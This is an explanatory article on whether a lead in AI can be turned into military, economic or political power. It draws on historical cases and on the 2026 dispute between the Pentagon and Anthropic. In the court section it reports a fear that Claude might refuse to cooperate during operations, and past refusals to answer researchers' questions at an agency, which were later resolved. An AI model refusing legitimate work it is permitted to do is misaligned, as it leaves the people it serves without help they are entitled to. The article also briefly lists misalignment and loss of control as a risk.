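# Turning a Lead in AI into Military, Economic and Political Power

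## What it takes to turn an AI lead into power

An AI lead is the head start that one company or state has over its rivals in building the most capable artificial intelligence systems. The contest is mainly between the United States and China. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing-cluster performance and China had about 15 per cent, according to Adam Segal in *The AI Balance of Power*. Many people in government and in the AI industry expect the winner to gain far more than sales. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy statement by the developer of the Claude models, claims that AI will soon be powerful enough to alter the balance of power among nations. But a better model has no effect until somebody puts it to use, and a rival government may then find a way to cope with the result.

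The debate often refers to two hypothetical kinds of AI system. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match human performance on a wide variety of tasks, and superintelligence would surpass human intelligence in every field. An *AI capability lead* is the time, in months, that a rival needs to match the leader's best AI systems, whatever level those have reached. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, a 2026 opinion article, puts the gap between leading American and Chinese models at two to three months but gives no source. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities a country leads in, by how much and for how long. A single number cannot capture all of this, because a country may be ahead in models that write software but behind in robots or power stations.

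Power comes in three kinds. Military power is the ability to defend, destroy or seize by force. Economic power is the ability to produce, and to supply or withhold what others need. Political power is the ability to get governments and populations, at home or abroad, to do what they otherwise would not. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), divides power slightly differently, placing a state's ability to understand and adapt to its surroundings alongside force and resources. That ability contributes to all three kinds of power.

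An AI model has a capability if it can do a task when asked, such as finding an unknown flaw in a rival's military software. The *conversion lag* is the time from having that capability to having a working effect in the world, such as a fielded weapon or higher output. The *unmatched window* starts when the leader has that effect and ends when a rival matches or counters it.

### The claim that months could be decisive

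The most ambitious claims concern a *decisive strategic advantage*, which means superiority great enough to impose one's will on all rivals and to keep doing so. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in 2014 as enough technological and other advantage for "complete world domination", and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adopts his definition. Winning a war would not by itself meet this standard, because the leader has to prevail over all rivals and then stay ahead of them.

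The best-known version of this claim is in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, whose work could compress a century of military development into less than a decade. He uses the Gulf War of 1991 to illustrate what a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided munitions, sensors and tank sights does in battle. The ground war took 100 hours. The American-led coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could open a military gap of that size.

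Aschenbrenner's claim about months is narrower. If AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up sharply (an "intelligence explosion"), a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones, and he finds it plausible that a lead of that length would be decisive. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this family of views the dominance doctrine. In its account, once human researchers no longer set the pace, the side with the better AI improves faster, so even a small lead grows. The doctrine assumes that the builders keep control of their AI. The paper also cites *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compare a nation with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. That comparison does not specify how long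 a head start would have to be.

The Gulf War is a weaker precedent than the casualty figures suggest. The coalition's soldiers already had their munitions and tank sights when the fighting began, so the war shows what fielded weapons can do but very little about how long it takes to turn a laboratory result into a weapon. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. And Saddam Hussein's government stayed in power for twelve years after the defeat, so the coalition fell short of imposing its will on Iraq permanently.

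Jacob Stokes takes the opposing view in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He stipulates that AGI exists or is imminent and asks what follows. Building it "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", in his words. The state that had it would still need to turn it into wealth, power and influence. The system would have to carry out specific valuable tasks, and do so cheaply enough to beat the other ways of getting them done. Sometimes, he thinks, the conversion could prove unworkable. He proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could shift power between the United States and China:

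- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- consolidated influence over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that their builders did not intend) or loss of control
- political effects further downstream

Growth falls under economic power, new weapons under military power, and the information environment and downstream effects mostly under political power. Misalignment differs from the others because it could cause the leading state to lose power. Stokes calls his method informed speculation, and the term applies equally to Aschenbrenner's essay, since nobody has yet observed a state with AGI.

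The two positions are closer than they sound. Aschenbrenner grants that unknown frictions could slow things down. When he writes of years, he is relying partly on robot factories and mass-produced drones, which take time to build. He writes of months only for routes that need much less construction: hacking that shuts down an enemy's forces, small drone swarms that threaten its leaders, and new bioweapons. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether any fast route is strong enough to decide a contest before the slow ones have an effect.

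### From a model to a rival's compliance

Suppose State A is six months ahead of State B in AI and wants B to give up a disputed island. B has nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, which give it a *second-strike capability*, meaning it can absorb a nuclear attack and still answer with unacceptable damage. B also has more manufacturing capacity than A, which is the core of a strong *industrial base* (the factories, suppliers, energy and skilled workers that a state can turn to production). A's best model can design a cheap autonomous drone able to overwhelm B's coastal defences.

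A's government first needs access to the model. Segal points out that private laboratories have most of the ability to develop frontier models and most of the insight into their strengths and weaknesses. A laboratory may object to how the government wants to use its model. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Once A has secured access, it needs a useful application. The drone has to work outside a simulation and pass the cost test in Stokes's CNAS report. The new design adds little if A's existing missiles can do the same job for less.

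To deploy a good design physically, State A must also find factories and parts, train crews and rewrite its plans. According to *The Path of Most Resistance*, an article from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, AGI could bring strategic surprise only if armed forces integrate its applications into their capabilities. Inkstick's *What does artificial intelligence really mean for global politics* draws on social-science research into how armed forces innovate. It argues that even supposedly autonomous systems depend on skilled staff to decide how to build, apply and refine them, and that the organisation around those staff affects the outcome. China has an advantage like State B's at this stage. It accounts for 54 per cent of the world's industrial robot installations and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries together, according to The Cipher Brief.

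Once A has fielded its drones, they must be effective against B, which will try to counter them. B can jam their signals, harden its defences or disperse the targets. It does not need AI as good as A's to do this, and it can start as soon as it learns what A is building.

Even if the drone succeeds, B may prefer to fight on rather than comply. A is attempting *coercion*, which means changing what another actor does by threat or limited force. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* considers much stronger innovations than a drone, including one that makes the whole battlefield transparent. Such an innovation would give its owner a significant advantage in war, but several constraints on turning military capability into political outcomes would remain, and the innovation might make them worse.

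If any one step fails, the drone won't win the island, but A's lead may still be useful because A can try several routes at once. A cyber operation requires building far less than a fleet of drones does, and a larger economy may require building more, so the same six-month lead can be very valuable on one route and worthless on another.

### How long the advantage lasts

Whether A gets an unmatched window at all depends on the order of a few dates. The timing sum that follows is this reference's own arithmetic, with no published model behind it. Count every date in months from the day A has the capability. L is A's lead, Cl is the leader's conversion lag, Cr is the rival's, and T is the date on which B fields a counter. A fields the effect at Cl. B gains the same capability at L and fields its own version at L + Cr. A's window therefore opens at Cl and closes when B matches or counters, whichever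 comes first:

unmatched window = the smaller of (L + Cr) and T, minus Cl

If A leads B by six months on a route that consists almost entirely of software, each state needs one month to convert, and B has no counter, then A acts in month 1 and B in month 7. This gives A a window of six months. On a hardware route, A might need 36 months while B, with its greater manufacturing capacity, needs 24. B would then field its weapon in month 30, despite starting six months later, and A would field its own in month 36. A's window would be minus six months, because B would have the weapon first even though it trails in AI. These lags are illustrations, not estimates of any real programme, and the table shows the results for other values.

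| Case | L | Cl | Cr | T | Window (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, equal lags | 6 | 1 | 1 | none | 6 |
| Hardware, B builds faster | 6 | 36 | 24 | none | −6 |
| Hardware, equal lags | 6 | 36 | 36 | none | 6 |
| Hardware, equal lags, B finds a counter | 6 | 36 | 36 | 38 | 2 |
| Hardware, B builds faster, both lags halve | 6 | 18 | 12 | none | 0 |
| Hardware, B builds faster, A's lead grows | 18 | 36 | 24 | none | 6 |
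| Software, B steals the model in month 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | none | 2 |

A lead can survive slow conversion. If both states need 36 months, A still gets its six months, only three years later. If B has no counter, A's window shrinks by however much longer A takes to convert than B, and disappears once that difference equals the lead. Delay also gives B longer to find a counter. If both states take 36 months, a counter in month 38 takes away four of A's six months, and a counter in month 36 or earlier takes away all six.

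AI may itself shorten the lags, and the arithmetic then partly supports Aschenbrenner. If both lags halve in the hardware case, A's deficit disappears, and if they keep shrinking in proportion, the window approaches the full six months. The faster both sides can convert, the more the AI lead matters and the less B's older manufacturing advantage does. But getting there is hard for A, because it has to build the first automated factories with the suppliers and workers it already has.

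The lead can also grow or shrink. If automated research stretches A's six months to 18, the hardware case goes from a deficit to a six-month window. If a rival steals a copy of the model in month 2, the lead shrinks to two months, however good A's researchers are. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that poor security made it trivial for China to infiltrate American laboratories, and Stokes's CNAS report advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. But American intelligence agencies have for decades lacked the organisation to collect technological secrets systematically, according to an account of the report in Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026).

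All of this assumes a known starting date. Stokes allows that AGI may emerge gradually and out of sight. If so, B may not know that the period has begun, and A may not know how much of it is left.

A positive window is also much less than a decisive strategic advantage. If A alone has a weapon for six months, it loses that advantage afterwards unless it uses the time to stop B from catching up, for instance by sabotaging B's AI programme, or A's economy has meanwhile entered the self-reinforcing growth that RAND calls a decisive economic advantage. Otherwise, B is in roughly the position that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe for the losers of a race that confers no decisive advantage, behind for now but free to catch up. During the window, B's submarines and mobile launchers also limit how hard A can press.

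## Earlier technology leads and what they won

Six months is a short lead by historical standards. Europe's industrial lead over China and India lasted decades, and the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years. The table gives rough figures for six cases, including the time each holder needed to turn an invention into a working force.

| Case | Lead | Time to field | What it won | What it did not win |
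|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, from 1519 | Centuries, in steel and guns | None: the soldiers brought their weapons | Two empires, with much local help | Disputed: how much the weapons achieved |
| European industry, 1790–1914 | Decades | Decades | Control of most of the world's land | Supremacy for any one European state |
| HMS *Dreadnought*, 1906 | About 3 years | 14 months to build | A brief advantage in one type of ship | An end to the naval race |
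| British aircraft carrier, 1918 | About 3 years | Others found the best use first | Spotter aircraft for battleships | Leadership in carrier warfare |
| American nuclear monopoly, 1945–49 | 4 years | Weeks for two bombs, over 4 years for a war-winning arsenal | A part in Japan's surrender, confidence to guarantee Western Europe | Soviet concessions |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 20–30 years | About a decade for the main tank | Kuwait, at very low cost | Lasting control of Iraq |

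### Large wins after long leads

In 1790 China made roughly a third of the world's manufactured goods, and Europe and India about a quarter each, according to an article on the CNAS website (2021). By 1900 Europe's share was 62 per cent, China's 6 per cent and India's less than 2 per cent. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 per cent of the world's land.

Industry cannot explain all of that 80 per cent, because Europeans had taken much of the Americas before they had factories. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that industrialisation came in waves over decades and was revolutionary because the eventual change was so large. It also changed the basis of power, since a state now needed coal, iron and the capacity to use them.

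Europe's industrial lead was overwhelming against the people Europeans colonised, but it gave no single state a decisive strategic advantage, because rival states shared it. Britain, France and Germany had much the same weapons, so none could impose its will on the others, and in 1914 they turned their factories to fighting each other. Countries outside Europe could industrialise too, as Japan did before it defeated Russia in 1905.

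The Spanish conquests took much less time. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. The Aztecs had nothing to match Spanish steel, horses and guns. But most of the army that besieged the capital was indigenous, much of it from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. Smallpox had reached the city the year before and killed the emperor. In Peru, Francisco Pizarro arrived in 1532 at the end of a civil war between two claimants to the Inca throne. Historians still argue over how much the weapons mattered. State A has no such allies or epidemic to help it in its dispute with State B, so anyone who compares superintelligence to the conquistadors has to explain what would take their place.

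The Gulf War is a better documented case, and scholars disagree about why the coalition lost so few troops. The usual explanation is the coalition's technology, and a rival explanation is the weakness of the Iraqi army. Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, argues that neither is enough. The coalition lost 240 of its 795,000 troops, a rate less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967, and even the best published forecast of its losses was too high by a factor of three.

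Technology alone does not seem to explain this. The US Marines fought mainly in 1960s tanks without thermal sights (which detect heat through darkness and dust), yet they lost fewer tanks than the US Army did with its modern M1A1s. At the Army's desert training centre, a resident force that simulates an enemy with T-72 tanks, the type Iraq's best units used, almost always beats visiting units with M1A1s.

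Iraqi weakness alone doesn't explain the lopsided result of the 1991 Gulf War either. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the air campaign, and Biddle conservatively estimates that at least 600 of them fought back. Other armies had fought about as badly as Iraq's without losing so one-sidedly.

He argues that the two causes multiplied each other. Iraq's elite Republican Guard piled loose sand around its tanks instead of digging them in. The sand could not stop a modern tank round, and on a flat desert the mounds were visible from thousands of metres away. The Guard's observation posts also failed to warn the main force of the attack. Weeks of coalition air strikes made this second mistake worse, because Iraqi crews had learned to leave their tanks and take shelter. Many tanks were therefore empty when the ground attack began.

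Biddle tested the idea on the Battle of 73 Easting, in which three American cavalry troops (company-sized units) destroyed 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles and lost one of their own to Iraqi fire. The Institute for Defense Analyses and the US Army had built a computer simulation of the battle and could rerun it under different conditions.

| American side | Iraqi errors | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
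| As in the real battle | Exposed positions, no warning | 2 |
| As in the real battle | Exposed positions only | about 2 |
| As in the real battle | No warning only | 5 |
| As in the real battle | Neither | almost 50 |
| No thermal sights | Both | 16 |
| No thermal sights | Exposed positions only | 39 |
| No thermal sights, no air supremacy | Both | 40 |
| Full technology, badly spread-out formation | Both | more than 25 |

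Against simulated defenders who made neither mistake, the Americans lost more than 70 per cent of their vehicles, even with every technical advantage. A simulation of one battle in a sandstorm is weak evidence by itself, and Biddle grants that it cannot replace observation of real events, but it agrees with the record of the Marines and the training centre. Chinese military writers drew a different lesson from the 1991 Gulf War. According to The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018), they mention better training but emphasise joint operations and new technology most.

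State B can take only partial comfort from this finding, because in the simulation a single mistake was enough to get the defenders annihilated. Biddle concludes that the more advanced the attacker's weapons are, the closer to perfect the defence must be. Troops who dig in properly and post working lookouts might blunt A's drone attack if the technology gap resembles that of 1991, but a much larger gap could leave them no room for error. If AI plans the attack and flies the drones, it might also supply some of the skill that Biddle treats as separate from technology.

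Besides its technology, the coalition had the advantages of time and diplomatic support. The American army began designing the M1 tank in the early 1970s and received the first ones in 1980. After invading Kuwait, Iraq gave the coalition more than five months to assemble. War on the Rocks also cites diplomacy, since 39 nations joined and Soviet cooperation helped make the United Nations Security Council an effective place to organise the response. A state that used an AI lead to seize territory could not expect the same support.

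### Short leads over capable rivals

Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought* in December 1906, 14 months after starting construction. The ship carried ten heavy guns where earlier battleships usually had four, and its steam turbines made it faster. Germany had its first equivalent in service in October 1909, and the United States had been designing similar ships before *Dreadnought* was finished. Britain had more of these ships than Germany in 1914 because it had kept building them. The new design also made Britain's large fleet of older battleships less valuable, which gave Germany a chance to compete from a more equal start.

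The nuclear monopoly is a harder test for the sceptics, because the bomb was far more destructive than any battleship. The United States used two bombs within a month of its first test. The Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993) gives a stockpile of 2 bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Air Force Magazine's *Atomic Boom and Bust* (2010) relies on these figures. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives a higher series, which runs from 6 to 235 over the same years. On either count, the arsenal was small for most of the monopoly.

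American planners did not think their atomic arsenal could win a war against the Soviet Union. Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* describes a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that studied an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities and reported in May 1949 that it would not defeat the country. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August. The war plan that the Joint Chiefs approved that December assumed that bombing would fail to stop a Soviet advance, that the Western allies would be too weak to hold Western Europe, and that they would have to fight their way back as they had in 1944. The conversion lag, here the time needed to build an arsenal that could win a war, was therefore longer than the American lead.

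The bomb also did little to make Stalin give way. Two weeks after Hiroshima, he signed a decree that turned the small Soviet project into a crash programme. At a foreign ministers' meeting in London that September, the Americans hoped Soviet diplomats would be more willing to compromise. Stalin instead took a harder line on the postwar settlement because he feared that any concession would invite more pressure. Holloway thinks the bomb made Soviet policy both more cautious about war and more stubborn in negotiation.

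The United States tried to turn its nuclear lead into a permanent settlement with the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled the raw materials and held a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which discuss this failure. According to one, Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. According to another, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics also contributed. State A would face the same difficulty if, during its six months, it offered a treaty that froze B in second place.

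In 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded the western sectors of Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe that July as a signal, although these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. The blockade lasted until May 1949, and an airlift kept the city supplied. The bombers may have discouraged an attack on the airlift, but they did not end the blockade quickly.

Some Americans considered a more drastic use of the monopoly, a preventive war against the Soviet Union before it could threaten the United States from the air. This idea became widespread after 1945, according to Gentile. Leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first went against a strong American ideal. The Joint Chiefs' study also suggests a practical objection, that such a war would probably have been long.

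The atomic monopoly gave Americans confidence. Holloway credits it with making them more willing to take on commitments abroad, above all the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. That was a substantial gain, but it came more from reassuring allies than from coercing a rival.

The United States kept a large nuclear lead after the Soviet test but found it hard to use. It had 299 bombs in 1950 by the Energy Department's count, while the Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for a third bomb until the last days of 1949. China, which had no bomb, still entered the Korean War against American forces in late 1950. When the Pentagon and the State Department studied using the bomb in the war, they found few good targets in Korea, and strikes on China risked a wider war that Washington wanted to avoid. America's NATO allies also objected strongly.

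### Who gains when a technology spreads

To explain why some leads last and others don't, Horowitz (2010) argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that adopting a military innovation takes both the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation able to change how it recruits, trains and fights. Innovations that mainly require money favour rich states, but those that require major organisational change can hurt the leading power, because its armed forces see little reason to change what has worked.

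The *Dreadnought* fits the first pattern. It was expensive, but a navy that already had battleships could use it without rethinking its own purpose, so rich rivals copied it. The aircraft carrier fits the second. The Royal Navy invented it in 1918 but, because it was the best in the world with battleships, saw the carrier as a base for aircraft that would spot targets for the battleships. The American and Japanese navies turned it into a mobile airfield and took the lead.

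*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) applies Horowitz's theory to AI and finds that the answer depends on how the technology develops. If military uses stay close to commercial products, they should spread quickly and first movers should gain little. If the important uses come out of secret defence research, or need more computing power than most states can afford, the first mover should keep its advantage for longer. The article deals with narrow systems that each do one task. Today's models are much more general, but the theory's two questions, about cost and upheaval, still apply to them.

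Jeffrey Ding looks beyond the armed forces and asks how widely a country uses a new technology, whereas an older school of thought expects power to go to the country that dominates the newest industry. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) apply this approach to general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have many uses and depend on changes in other technologies for their benefits. Their main example is electricity. A factory gained little by replacing its steam engine with one electric motor. The large gains came after owners rebuilt their plants so that each machine had its own motor.

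Armed forces adopted electricity just as slowly. The dynamo dates from 1871, but electricity played a notable military role in the First World War, more than 40 years later. Armed forces eventually used it for radio, searchlights, submarine propulsion and aiming guns, and it raised the output of the factories that supplied them. Ding and Dafoe argue that this gradual adoption favours countries with a strong civilian base in the technology. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930, and it fell behind Britain in military electrification.

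The two theories disagree about how quickly followers catch up. Horowitz takes seriously the possibility that commercial AI will spread fast and narrow the gap between armed forces. Ding and Dafoe reject the general claim that laggards catch up quickly in technologies of this kind. Separating access to AI from its use resolves part of the disagreement. B might obtain a model as good as A's within months and still take years to rebuild its logistics, factories and training around it, and A has the same work to do. B's factories will give it an edge only if it also has the engineers, computing power and electricity to use AI in them.

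### Whether faster research changes the odds

Six cases are too few to estimate how likely a lead is to pay off. People remember leads because something dramatic followed, so a list of famous ones probably exaggerates how often they pay off. Such a list also favours weapons that are easy to identify. Ding and Dafoe cite a systematic review of 60 military innovations, drawn from 73 books and articles, that does not mention electricity. Adding the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and post-2003 Iraq would lower the success rate, while adding the tracking of Soviet submarines in the Cold War would raise it.

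Another flaw in the sample is that every holder with a lead of decades faced a much weaker opponent, while most of those with a lead of a few years faced capable ones. We therefore can't tell from these cases how much of the success came from the length of the lead and how much from the weakness of the loser. The cases still give State A reason for caution, because its lead is short and its rival is strong.

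Defenders of the AI claim reply that a lead should be measured by progress rather than calendar time, because at the speed they expect, a lead of months could contain as much progress as an earlier lead of decades. *Situational Awareness* describes twentieth-century military history at that speed, with horses and trenches giving way to tank armies in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and to stealth and precision weapons a couple of years after that.

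The reply is sound in principle, but it depends on how much faster progress becomes. If a century of progress took a decade, ten times the old speed, A's six-month lead would be worth five years of ordinary progress. That is closer to the lead of the *Dreadnought* or the nuclear monopoly than to the lead in the Gulf War. At the same speed, a lead worth 20 to 30 years would take two to three years to open up, which roughly matches Aschenbrenner's estimate for a Gulf War-sized gap. For six months to be worth 20 to 30 years, progress would have to run 40 to 60 times faster than before. Progress would not speed up evenly, though, so A's six months would be worth far more during an intelligence explosion than before or after it.

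These calculations also cover only research progress. The American bomb programme had a proven design in 1945 but still had too few bombs in 1949, and faster research would have helped only if it had also sped up plutonium production and weapons assembly. The Modern War Institute at West Point notes that the bomb's impact was immediate and visible to everyone, whereas even a powerful AI might not have an effect overnight. It also allows for the possibility of a "wonder weapon" that disables an enemy's command systems, which would put A closer to the software case in the timing calculation.

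## Whether a government can use a private laboratory's lead

In the software case of the timing calculation, State A needs one month to turn a new capability into a working effect. It can act that fast only if its government can run the model, and the best models belong to companies. The table lists what a government needs before its forces can use a company's model. The times are rough judgements, based mostly on American experience in 2026.

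| What the government needs | Likely time | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Legal access | Days to weeks | Contracting |
| Agreed terms of use | Weeks to months, possibly never | Disputes over forbidden uses |
| Security clearance and classified computing | Months for a new supplier, days for an update | Approval of people and machines that handle secrets |
| Connection to its own data | Months to years | Old systems and security rules |
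| Trained staff | Years for a whole force | Habits and working methods |
| Authority to act on the output | Weeks for office work, years for lethal force | Law, testing and trust |

In early March 2026 Anthropic was the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The Pentagon then had to replace it. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the work had already moved. New suppliers therefore needed roughly half a year to take over most of the work.

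Updates from an existing supplier can arrive much faster. A Pentagon official claimed that the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Four days is probably a best case. Officials also told the Times in August that they had almost finished replacing Anthropic, at close to 100 per cent, a month before Michael gave a lower figure.

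Officials may also be unable to make full use of a model on government systems. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, did not let the official connect a model to an inbox or build agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks). This is one person's estimate, but a twelvefold difference could easily outweigh six months of progress in the model.

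The time needed for training and for granting authority is harder to estimate. The estimate that training would take years rests on Horowitz's argument that armed forces are slow to change how they train and fight. As for authority, the Pentagon's Maven system already uses commercial models to analyse intelligence and suggest targets for air strikes in the war with Iran, so officers can act on AI output while still making the decisions themselves. Letting a weapon choose its own targets would need far more testing and legal review.

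### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Its officials say Anthropic began with 25 pages of restrictions, which months of talks reduced to bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected that Raytheon does not dictate how the armed forces use its missiles. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that some uses of AI could undermine democratic values and others were beyond what the technology can do safely, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Bans Federal Agencies From Using Anthropic’s AI*.

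The two sides also disagree about an earlier conversation on missile defence. Semafor reported in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that, according to people familiar with the administration, Amodei suggested officials check with Anthropic during an attack. The company called this "patently false" and said that every contract it had proposed would allow missile defence. The Pentagon had good reason to want a clear answer in advance, because an officer under attack has no time to settle whether a use is allowed, but by Anthropic's account it had already offered one.

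On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously used only for foreign firms, and told military contractors to end all business with it. The formal letter was narrower, and Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (the administration's name for the Defense Department), read it as covering only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts. He offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost during the transition. On 4 March, the day the letter arrived, Michael was still emailing the company that "we are very close here", according to Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026).

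The deadline for removing Anthropic's products kept changing. Hegseth's six-month deadline would have fallen on 27 August, but a 6 March memo implied 2 September and a 2 April memo implied 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The Air Force did not issue its own order until 21 May. On 9 July its research laboratory told contractors to report every use of the products by 1 August and remove them all by 1 September. Even reporting this use was difficult, because software firms build on one another's products and a contractor may not know that a program relies on Claude.

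About a month later, the Air Force told contractors to stand by and said they did not have to remove anything for now. A Pentagon official said this guidance was temporary and the department-wide ban still held, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

Meanwhile, Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported in April that the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model that is especially good at finding and exploiting software flaws. But the agency's access was unreliable. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a partial cut-off in June, and in August officials described the agency's use of Mythos as "experimental".

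Anthropic challenged the government in two courts and won in one. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the Pentagon had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She accepted that the department may choose its suppliers, but found that Anthropic had no hidden access to models running on national security systems, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one.

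The results differ because the statute in the California case concerns sabotage by an adversary, while the one in the Washington case covers manipulation by any person, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The Washington judges therefore did not need to find hostile intent, and they accepted the government's fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic later resolved such refusals. Neither case gives the government a right to demand a model, because both concern its right to exclude one.

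The Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

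Leaving the terms unsettled until Claude was deep inside military systems harmed both the Pentagon and Anthropic. The Pentagon spent about seven months replacing Anthropic, longer than the United States' lead over China in AI, which American experts estimate at six months or less. Claude stayed in use while the replacements arrived, so the Pentagon still had AI, but the ban kept Mythos out of ordinary military work. Anthropic spent those months in court and claims to have lost billions of dollars in business, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

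A similar dispute could use up State A's whole lead. If an argument over terms delayed A by seven months in the software case, its conversion lag would rise to eight months and B would act a month before A. If A's classified computers already ran a second laboratory's model, two months behind the best, A could switch at once and keep four months of its six-month window. This example supports Michael's view that relying on a single model is a mistake.

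### What each side can threaten

A contract is the cheapest way for the government to influence a laboratory, but it gives the government little leverage over a company with large civilian sales. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. The company raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November.

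The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic Pentagon breakdown* reports that Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic and later dropped the threat. The government might be able to use the law to get a product that the company already sells. It is much less clear whether the government could force engineers to retrain a model to remove its restrictions, and a lawsuit on that point might last longer than the company's lead. Using the Act would also have weakened the case for the ban, because Judge Lin saw a contradiction in treating a company as both essential and a threat.

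Licensing lets a government block a release or a foreign sale. In June 2026 the American government barred foreigners from accessing Mythos, including some of the engineers who had developed it, and lifted the ban two weeks later. In August it told the leading laboratories that it would review new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. Such controls can stop a company from selling a model but cannot make it useful to an army. They also slow the leader more than its rivals, because the August review exempts open models, whose code users can customise, and Chinese firms make many of these.

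Nationalisation would give the state the model and the computers that run it. The price would be enormous. Adevărul gives two conflicting values for Anthropic at its listing, about $1.3 trillion and $1.5 trillion. A takeover would probably also need a new law. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it. The engineers could still resign, leaving A with today's best model but without the people who could keep it ahead.

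The company's simplest option is to refuse, but the consequences quickly reach its customers. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that within days of the ban, ten defence start-ups backed by one investor were replacing Claude in their military work. Anthropic could afford to lose this business, but a laboratory that lived on government contracts probably could not. The law offers only partial protection. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, Judge Lin left open whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are themselves protected speech.

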